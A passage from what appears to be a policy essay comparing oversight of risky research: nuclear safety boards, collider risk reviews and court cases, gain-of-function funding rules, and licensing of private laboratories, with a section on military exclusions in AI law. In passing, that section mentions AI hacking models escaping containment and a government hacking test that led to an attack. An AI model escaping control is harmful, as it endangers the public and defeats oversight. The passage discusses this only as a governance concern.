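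That year the department issued an order limiting what the board could see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that some of the order's restrictions had no basis in the law. Congress had already amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's access, and the department replaced its order six months later. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it anything in the previous six months.

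On 10 March 2026 two senior officials told the department's site managers in a memo to withhold anything they thought might fall outside the authority of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and never to give the board draft safety standards. The board (2026) published the memo with its objections in April. The officials argued that the board is only an adviser, that many buildings on nuclear sites are not defence nuclear facilities, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. They also complained that the board's staff sometimes overreached.

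The board has the better legal case on access. The statute entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it "considers necessary", and lets the secretary refuse only people who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The statute does exclude weapons safety, but the next sentence gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work. The officials are right, though, that the board can't enforce these rights.

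In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review electrical testers at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The department also refused to provide its schedule of subcritical experiments in Nevada, which study nuclear materials without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the board could not easily plan its oversight of them.

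The board was poorly placed to resist because it had only one member left. Administrations of both parties had left its other seats empty, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on a campaigning website. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations. In July it stopped publishing many of its routine safety reports (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026). The dispute over the Nevada site was still going on in late November, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

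The department has also started to apply its own system to private companies. It is overseeing a programme to build at least three experimental commercial reactors, and it rewrote its safety orders to speed up the programme. OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the department shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, objected that the department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that are hard to enforce. Michigan Public's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department published the orders a month after the first report. A private developer can therefore avoid the outside regulator if a government department sponsors its project.

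### Who reviewed the particle colliders

The Department of Energy also runs physics laboratories. In 1999 one of them, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared it could make a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter". In the worst case, a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter it touched into more of itself and, perhaps after many years, consume the Earth.

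Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to assess this and other disaster scenarios. They concluded in their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that known physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and saw no reason for delay. Judge Richard Posner later pointed out that all four either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for their own work. Jaffe had also called the safety question "absurd" in an interview during the review. A second review, by three physicists at the European laboratory CERN, also found RHIC safe. CERN was planning a similar experiment, which a delay at RHIC might have held up.

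The reviewers argued on theoretical grounds that a dangerous strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged, and that the collider would have to be able to make one, all of which seemed very unlikely. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei such as iron. These have been hitting the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

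Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found gaps in the second argument. Gold nuclei are more than three times as heavy as iron nuclei, and if only gold collisions can make dangerous strangelets, gold is too rare in cosmic rays for the Moon's survival to show that the collisions are safe. The CERN team had relied instead on collisions between cosmic rays in space, arguing that any dangerous strangelets would have drifted into stars and destroyed them. But a strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could be dangerous on Earth and still decay before reaching a star.

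Kent also found that both teams had misunderstood their own numbers. On one set of assumptions, the Moon argument showed only that the risk of destroying the Earth was no higher than about 1 in 10,000, so the true risk could have been zero. The Brookhaven team called this limit "a comfortable margin of error", but Johnson calculates that a risk that high would be equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. He points out that federal agencies regulating private companies often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. After Kent complained, the team revised the limit to 1 in 100,000 and removed the word "comfortable".

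The CERN team wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but they had shown only that the risk was at most 1 in 500 million per year. A yearly risk at that limit adds up to a 63 per cent chance of disaster over 500 million years. The Brookhaven team then described the CERN limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was absurd, because it implies that a yearly risk of 1 in 5 would be safe enough, which means about a two-in-three chance of losing the planet within five years.

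Kent did not think that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth, and noted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. The reviewers were very probably right. But they made elementary mistakes about risk in papers meant to reassure the public, and when a stated risk is tiny, the chance that the argument contains a mistake can matter more than the stated figure. Kent could find these mistakes only because both reviews were public. In a classified programme, people with a reason to look for such mistakes might never see the reviews.

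The reviews also went out of date. By 2016 Brookhaven had run the collider longer than the ten years its reviewers assumed, greatly increased the number of collisions and begun using uranium. Johnson found that it had not commissioned a new safety assessment.

CERN did somewhat better with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008. Four of the five physicists who wrote that year's safety report worked at CERN, but a committee of mostly outside scientists endorsed it. The report also addressed a known gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Anything cosmic rays make in the atmosphere tends to fly straight through the Earth, while a collider might make something slow enough to stay. The report therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast particles and have survived for a very long time.

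### Why no court ruled on the colliders' safety

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the Department of Energy, CERN and others in 2008 to stop the LHC. They argued that American agencies had helped pay for it without a proper environmental study. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.*, 2008). The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project, so she held that it was not a "major federal action" and the environmental law did not apply.

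In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected Wagner's appeal on a different ground, his lack of standing. Anyone who sues in a federal court must first show standing, which requires a "credible threat of harm". Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) quotes the judges' reasoning that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", which was too speculative.

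Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had rejected a similar complaint in February 2010. A German citizen wanted her government, as a member of CERN, to act against the experiments. The court held that she had not coherently explained how they could cause the disaster she feared, and that the size of the disaster did not excuse her from doing so.

These rulings put the burden of proof on the objector from the start, so the experiment went ahead if the evidence was inconclusive. Wagner had to show that the collider posed a credible danger before he could get a hearing on whether it was dangerous. He had to do this without the power to demand documents or question witnesses, which a full hearing would have given him.

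The courts had good reason for caution, because if imagining a catastrophe were enough to get a trial, one determined litigant could hold up any laboratory in the country. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, which summarises a brief filed in the case, calls the suit an attempt at a "judicial veto of valuable research". Johnson nevertheless argues that generalist judges may assess such risks better than an agency can, because they have no stake in the experiment. A court could ask who chose the reviewers and whether anyone independent had checked their calculations, without having to settle the physics. The RHIC reviews would have done badly on both questions.

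### Government and military exclusions in AI law

The exclusion in the FRONTIER Act is short and vague. A company that builds a hacking model under a military contract could argue that any risk from the work is the government's. A verifier might reply that training the model and keeping it from escaping are still the company's activities. The bill doesn't settle which view is correct. The word "lawful" barely limits the exclusion, since no statute specifically restricts how a federal agency may train a frontier model. Even without the exclusion, an agency that trained one itself would probably not be subject to the bill's main duties, because it would have no sales revenue.

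The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company builds them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little room to cover these systems. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered for those uses.

That leaves the agencies' own internal rules. The closest US equivalent to a proof requirement is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops use them. The people proposing a weapon have to show, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Unlike most AI laws, the directive covers development as well as use. But all the reviewers work for the Pentagon,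 and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

In October 2024, the White House issued a framework for other national security uses of AI, including in intelligence. It prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" systems. It mostly covered how agencies use AI and contained little about when they may train or experiment on a dangerous model. Agencies' own AI officers could grant waivers, and a president can withdraw such a framework without asking Congress.

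Defenders of the exclusions have some strong arguments. A verifier who sees everything in a military AI programme is an obvious target for foreign spies, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. A safety review could delay a defence against an attack already under way, and a state that suspects a rival of secretly running the same experiment will be especially unwilling to wait. Elected leaders answer for national defence, so hesitating to give a licensed private firm a veto over it is reasonable.

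These are good reasons to make outside review secret and fast, but not to go without it. Escaped software is equally dangerous whether soldiers or a company wrote it. Government experiments with AI have already gone wrong, including the hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026. The institute disclosed that incident, but a secret military programme would have less reason to disclose one.

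A broad exclusion also gives private companies an incentive to move risky work into government contracts. The experimental reactors show that a department in a hurry may welcome those companies.

### What could replace self-review

Most US agencies already have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 27 audits and inspections in six months. Inspectors general can hold security clearances and demand documents, so they are well placed to find out whether a secret laboratory logged its failed containment tests. But they mostly review past events and can't stop an experiment. The president can also dismiss them, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

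Congress has more power, because it controls the money and can change the law. But it is slow, taking 19 months to overrule the Department of Energy's 2018 order, and in 2026 the department revived much the same position. Congress also depends on others to tell it what is happening. Its auditors can do this well. According to Cary, in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, they found that the department had lost 37 per cent of the federal staff overseeing the clean-up of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. For secret AI programmes, the intelligence and armed services committees could receive the safety cases, but few of their staff could judge them.

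Giving the work to an existing regulator would bring in more expertise, but one government agency can pressure another. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes reports that an official on loan from the Department of Energy told leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to expect to give blanket approval to the energy and defence departments' reactor projects. These are allegations, partly from the administration's political opponents. If they are true, even the best-established outside regulator in the field has trouble refusing another agency.

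A standing board of outside experts with security clearances looks more promising, despite the nuclear board's recent troubles. For more than three decades, that board's staff reviewed work at some of the most secret sites in the country, and the board says the department and its contractors gave them access "without hesitation" for most of that time. So secrecy doesn't rule out independent review. But the department can withhold documents, and presidents can leave board seats empty, while the work continues.

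A board for government AI research could avoid this if the law barred an agency from continuing an experiment whenever the review failed to happen. An agency that refused to hand over a relevant document would have to suspend the experiment until it did. Members would stay in office until the Senate confirmed their successors, so an administration could not disable the board by failing to nominate replacements. In an emergency the president could overrule the board, but only by signing a written explanation to the intelligence committees. A partial precedent is a 2019 presidential memorandum on spaceflight, which requires the president to approve the riskiest government launches of nuclear systems but lets the head of the sponsoring agency approve the others.

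Someone would still have to challenge the agency's safety argument. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent suggested using two teams of experts, one to argue that the experiment is safe and the other to look for flaws in that argument. Agencies could do this with cleared staff even in a secret programme, and it would cost little compared with a large training run. But if the laboratory's director chose both teams, as Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC reviewers, the critics might hold back. The board should choose the second team, preferably from people who don't need the experiment's results for their own work.

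## How far do rules attached to public funding reach?

Governments can also influence research that they fund but do not carry out, by setting conditions that researchers must accept in return for public money. An agency can usually impose these conditions without a new law. The burden of proof then falls almost automatically on the researcher, because an applicant who leaves the funder in doubt gets no grant. However, researchers can avoid the conditions by not applying for public money. Biology has the longest record with such rules, going back to the 1970s.

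### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium could carry a toxin or a cancer gene out of the laboratory. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and the next year scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, worked out precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set a containment level for each kind of experiment and forbade a few kinds.

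The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal research money, so a drug company could legally ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, many of which would have extended the rules to industry. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the work. Scientists lobbied hard against it. They also had new evidence that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn, and Congress passed none of the others.

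Congress would not extend the NIH guidelines to privately funded research, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for experiments at the second-highest containment level. In the summer of 1976 the city council asked for a moratorium on such work and appointed a board of local residents to study the question. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made these rules binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It later added a permit system that covered commercial production.

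Elsewhere, companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, for several reasons. Congress could have revived the bills after any scare. If a firm ignored the guidelines and had an accident, a victim's lawyer could have presented the guidelines to a jury as the normal standard of care. New firms such as Genentech relied on university scientists who already worked under the rules, and a company hoping to sell a drug would eventually need FDA approval. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary procedure for companies to submit their plans, with protection for trade secrets. Eli Lilly sought NIH's approval to grow insulin-making bacteria in large volumes, although no law required it to.

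Companies probably followed the NIH guidelines mainly because compliance kept getting easier. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments no longer needed its approval. It is hard to know whether companies would have obeyed if the evidence had shown more danger and the rules had become stricter every year, which is the more likely direction for frontier AI. Federal officials did not inspect the companies, so their good record is largely self-reported.

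Cambridge is better evidence that a rule can cover everyone. Biogen set up there soon after the city introduced permits, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance isn't the reason for that growth, but it evidently didn't drive companies away.

### Experiments on people

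American rules on human research have the same gap. The Common Rule, which federal departments adopted jointly in 1991, generally requires informed consent and advance approval by an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. It covers research that those departments conduct or fund. The FDA has similar rules for drug and medical device trials, whoever funds them. Neither set of rules covers a privately funded study that tests no medical product, such as a company's psychology experiment on its own customers.

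In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users without asking them to take part. For a week it showed some of them fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote very slightly gloomier posts. Facebook's Adam Kramer and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014, to widespread anger.

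Hancock worked at Cornell University, which receives a lot of federal money and has a review board. The board decided it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal's editors later published a note of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. A funding condition can therefore fail to cover an experiment that a funded university helps design, if someone else carries it out.

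Maryland had closed this gap within its own borders in 2002, with a law that requires anyone doing research on people to follow the federal rules, regardless of who pays. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a study that breaks it. James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors at the University of Maryland, argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken the law, since some of its users lived in the state. They asked the attorney general to act, but he did not sue. A legislature can extend a funding condition to everyone in a few sentences, but enforcing it takes an official who is willing to confront a large company.

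In 2015 the federal government proposed a smaller step, applying the Common Rule to every clinical trial at an institution that receives federal research money. It dropped this proposal from the final version in 2017.

### What two funding pauses stopped

The government can also withdraw money from work already begun, and has done so twice with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whether or not they had federal money, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who had worked on bird flu, told NPR (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for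 controversial virus research*, 2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments under way.

The pause stopped 21 projects at first. NIH later let ten continue, and the other 11 stayed on hold until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Kawaoka was one of the first two scientists to win approval under the new system. The government only asked privately funded laboratories to pause, and they did not have to tell anyone whether they had complied.

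The second pause has been broader, and has already lasted almost a year and a half. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but took more than 14 months. In the meantime researchers could not be sure which of the older policies applied, as Kuiken (2025) noted in a briefing for Congress.

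Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended NIH awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had listed another 172 that NIH might suspend. Officials had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis projects because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. The group objected that most of the suspended studies used standard methods to study how tuberculosis already resists drugs and evades the immune system. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infection, and the group put the toll at 1.3 million the previous year.

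According to the group, Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. NIH defended this in a statement included in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said it had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute for every project that might meet the definition, but the staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. In NIH's view, the order required it to stop every candidate project first and assess them afterwards.

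That way of applying a burden of proof is coherent and might have been defensible for a few weeks, but nobody was available to review the researchers' proof. When NIH announced the suspensions in June 2025, it said it would not consider exceptions for projects that met the order's definition, and the independent body that could clear them did not yet exist. By contrast, almost half of the projects affected by the earlier pause got permission to continue.

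The new policy did not end the suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps them in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says 40 projects were still on hold in September, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others study antibodies without using the pathogen directly. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a web page of rule changes for researchers, still listed the projects as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

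### The policy of July 2026

The new policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The first is that the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
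- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The second condition is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The older policies relied partly on lists of named pathogens, but this one could apply to any pathogen.

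A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that is less likely to lead to one of the seven outcomes, but for which relevant experts judge the likelihood to be "non-trivial". The policy gives no percentages, so reasonable reviewers could disagree about where "non-trivial" ends and "substantial" begins. Where they draw that line determines whether an applicant's work is reviewed or banned.

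For potential cases, the policy requires proof. The researcher and a university committee must write an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that it will not produce any of the prohibited results. They can't win approval by showing that strong containment would make a dangerous experiment safe enough. This requirement is much narrower than a safety case and may be easier for a reviewer to check, but even the best-run laboratory in the country can't get federal money for the banned work.

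The assessment goes to an independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Officials can ask for a decision within 30 days in a declared health emergency or when national security is at stake. Under the policy, a missed 90-day target doesn't count as approval, so the researcher has to keep waiting.

Under the policy, the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the final decision. The funding agencies also set up the review body, whose members can include government officials. But the reviewers must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, was therefore only partly right when he wrote, in an article that 虎嗅网 quotes, that agencies will no longer be able to grade their own homework. The policy also covers scientists in the government's own laboratories, which makes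 it one of the few recent rules to apply the same requirement to agencies and outsiders.

Every scientist who applies for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the research involves such a risk, and a university official certifies the application. Most research never reaches the review body, because the applicant states that it involves no such risk. The policy therefore depends heavily on those statements being correct.

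The review body "may" audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of attestations each year. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, but 25 per cent is a maximum, and there is no minimum. Suppose a scientist makes one false attestation a year for five years, and an audit always exposes a false attestation. If the body audits 25 per cent of attestations, the chance of catching the scientist is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. If it audits only 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The body has to staff these audits as well as its 90-day reviews, so the actual audit rate may be closer to 2 per cent.

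A scientist who deliberately makes a false attestation can lose all federal research funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. Agencies may also treat one employee's violation as the university's own. Compliance becomes "material" to the government's decision to pay under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and lets a whistleblower sue on its behalf. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false could therefore have a financial reason to report it, and the risk of being reported may deter more people than the audits do.

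### Objections to the policy, and the replies

Scientists on both sides of the long-running argument over gain-of-function research dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long wanted stricter controls. He says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

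Wain-Hobson responds to the complaint about vagueness in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He thinks no list could anticipate everything biologists might try, so doubtful cases should go to a panel. This is persuasive if the panel works quickly and publishes enough of its reasoning for researchers to learn how it judges such cases. The panel must report on its recommendations once a year, so researchers may have to wait a while to find out.

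Gronvall points out in 虎嗅网 that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The policy allows for this by requiring scientists to stop work and notify their funder within 24 hours if a funded project might meet the definition of dangerous research. But it also permits penalties for failing to "recognize" an unexpected danger, so a scientist could lose funding for an honest misjudgement. A cautious university might then discourage whole lines of low-risk work. Congress or the agencies could reduce this problem by punishing concealment and recklessness but not mistakes that competent colleagues would also have made.

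Critics also say that a ban has its own dangers. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, argues that the policy covers broad categories of research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should instead invest in safe facilities and training. The health department replies that it will keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and the policy expressly allows developing essential medical countermeasures.

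The dispute is over how much the most dangerous experiments contribute to drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, distinguishes research on natural viruses, which he thinks scientists have a duty to do, from research that makes viruses more dangerous. He challenges defenders of the second kind to name one such product that it has helped to develop. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) gives him some support. It found broad agreement that such work could be dangerous, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. It also found that the work had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread.

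The evidence on benefits is thin, however. Seven of the 11 journal sources that GAO found useful were commentaries, and only two were research articles. Basic research can also take decades to produce a medicine, and by then few people could say which experiment led to it. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the researcher, this uncertainty is a reason not to fund the riskiest work. It is a much weaker reason to suspend tuberculosis studies, because their danger is also unproven and new drugs are clearly needed.

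### Four laboratories

Suppose four groups want to find out which mutations would help a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The first has a federal grant. The second works at a university that receives federal grants, but a private foundation is paying for this project. The third is a company that has never taken federal money. The fourth uses an AI model to predict the mutations and will not make any virus.

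| Laboratory | Does the ban apply? | What the policy requires | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded project | Yes | Written attestation; review if the case is doubtful; an immediate stop if the work may be prohibited | Loss of funding; up to five years' exclusion |
| Private project at a funded university | No | The university identifies the project and reports it once a year | The same, for failing to report |
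| Company with no federal money | No | Nothing | Possible trouble with future grants or contracts |
| Purely computational work | No, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern | Attestation, if federally funded | As for the first laboratory, for a false attestation |

The first group would have to change or abandon its experiment, but the second could go ahead. The second group's university must check all its life-science research against the definitions, but the prohibition covers only the federally funded part. The university is "strongly encouraged" to plan how to stop dangerous work that others pay for. It reports such work to its main federal funder once a year, so the group could start and finish the experiment between two reports.

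The 2025 order seems intended to reach further. It called for grant terms under which a recipient certifies that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain dangerous research. This wording may cover only work in foreign countries. If it also covers domestic research, a university would have to choose between the foundation's project and its federal grants. The 2026 policy leaves this certification out of its list of required grant terms but keeps the whole order in effect. Agencies could settle the question in their guidance.

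The order also called for a public source of information on dangerous projects, including privately funded ones as far as the law allowed. Under the policy, agencies treat universities' reports on private projects as confidential business information where appropriate, so people living near the second laboratory might never learn about the work.

The policy only encourages the third group, the company, to adopt equivalent checks. Failing to do so "may affect" its chances of getting federal grants and contracts later. That matters to a start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but not to a company with other customers. The threat of losing funds is strongest against universities, some of which receive more than $1 billion a year in federal research money, and has no effect on anyone who doesn't want federal money. Some separate federal laws on dangerous pathogens bind the company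 regardless of its funding.

The fourth group can continue its work, even with federal money. The policy does not prohibit work done only on a computer, including the design of new biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This leaves much harmless modelling unrestricted, but a federally funded group could also publish a dangerous design, and the policy would not stop an unfunded company from building it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI's effects on biology, but the group has no power to stop such work.

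Frontier AI developers are mostly in the third laboratory's position. Investors and customers pay for their training runs, so a condition on research grants would bind university groups that can't afford such runs but not the companies that carry them out. A government could instead attach conditions to its AI purchases, requiring sellers to submit safety cases for their experiments as well as their products. That would influence developers with large government contracts, but any of them could give up the contracts if the research was worth more. The rule would not affect a laboratory with nothing to sell.

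### The missing law on private research

The policy acknowledges the gap in its first footnote, which says that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by Americans. The policy also says that an interagency working group will explore how to manage the risks, including those of privately funded work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered research without federal funding. The order of May 2025 was meant to change that. It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to produce a strategy for governing, limiting and tracking such research and to propose any legislation they needed. More than eight months after the deadline, the July 2026 policy still described this work as yet to be done. By early December 2026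 the working group appeared to have published neither a strategy nor a draft bill, though the government had issued new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which was one part of the task.

The Risky Research Review Act, Congress's best-known bill on the subject, would not fill the gap either. Sponsored by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, it would set up an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk biology. A Senate committee passed it 11 to 2 in July 2025, but the full Senate had still not voted on it when the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argued for it in 2026. The board would have firmer legal standing than one created by White House policy, but its power would still come from control over federal money.

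Even a law that applied to all laboratories would require someone to find them. GAO has repeatedly recommended creating a single federal body to evaluate the combined risks of the country's high-containment laboratories, including the risks of privately funded work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. As of December 2025, the government had not created one.

NIH is meanwhile replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes extending the rules beyond genetic engineering to natural pathogens and toxins. They would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, "irrespective of the source of funding". The second laboratory would therefore need to meet federal safety standards for its bird flu project, even though the July policy does not forbid the experiment. The company would remain outside the rules, as drug companies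 did in 1976. NIH also asked for comments on "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund.

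## What legal powers reach privately funded research?

A company that takes no federal money can ignore the conditions on federal grants, but it has to obey criminal and regulatory law. For decades, Britain and the United States have required private laboratories to get permission before some kinds of research. These laws cover particular dangerous materials, activities or information, regardless of who funds the research. By contrast, none of the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union requires a company to get permission before training a model.

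### Materials, activities and information

A company that wants to make one of the most dangerous strains of bird flu spread between mammals must first register with the federal government. Those strains are on the US list of select agents, several dozen pathogens and toxins that no laboratory may hold without registering. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

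The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used these powers in 2007 to halt all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection. The university later paid $1 million. But registration mainly lets a laboratory hold the virus, and the laboratory can choose most of its own experiments. Only a few kinds of experiment need separate approval, chiefly those that make an agent resistant to drugs or produce DNA for very potent toxins. Making bird flu spread more easily has not been one of them, so a registered company could probably run the experiment that the July 2026 policy forbids grant holders to run.

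Officials also have to find the laboratory. In December 2022 a local code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The CDC found no select agents there, though a congressional committee later criticised the agency for relying on labels instead of testing the samples. Nobody in the federal government had been looking for the laboratory, because the select agent programme inspects laboratories that register.

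Britain regulates the activity of genetically modifying organisms in containment. Anyone who plans to modify a microorganism must first assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes. For the lower two classes, they mostly need only notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Work in the upper two can't start without written consent, which normally takes up to 45 days at premises already approved for such work and up to 90 days elsewhere. Under a principle taken from a European directive, a laboratory that is unsure which class applies must use the stricter precautions unless it can satisfy the regulator that weaker ones are enough.

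HSE's regime is probably the best existing model for a rule on AI training. It applies to both companies and universities, places few requirements on routine work and gives officials a deadline measured in weeks. But HSE can rely on decades of experience with similar organisms, and an AI regulator would have no equivalent.

Permission doesn't guarantee safety, however. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, where a government institute and the private vaccine maker Merial both held licences under a related law on animal pathogens. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains. The occupants had known about the drains but had not agreed who should pay to repair them.

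British law is stricter about human embryos. Since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can allow research on one beyond 14 days. An applicant must satisfy the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority that the project needs human embryos, so the burden of proof concerns necessity rather than danger. The biologist Kathy Niakan applied in September 2015 to edit genes in embryos at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the authority approved her project about four and a half months later.

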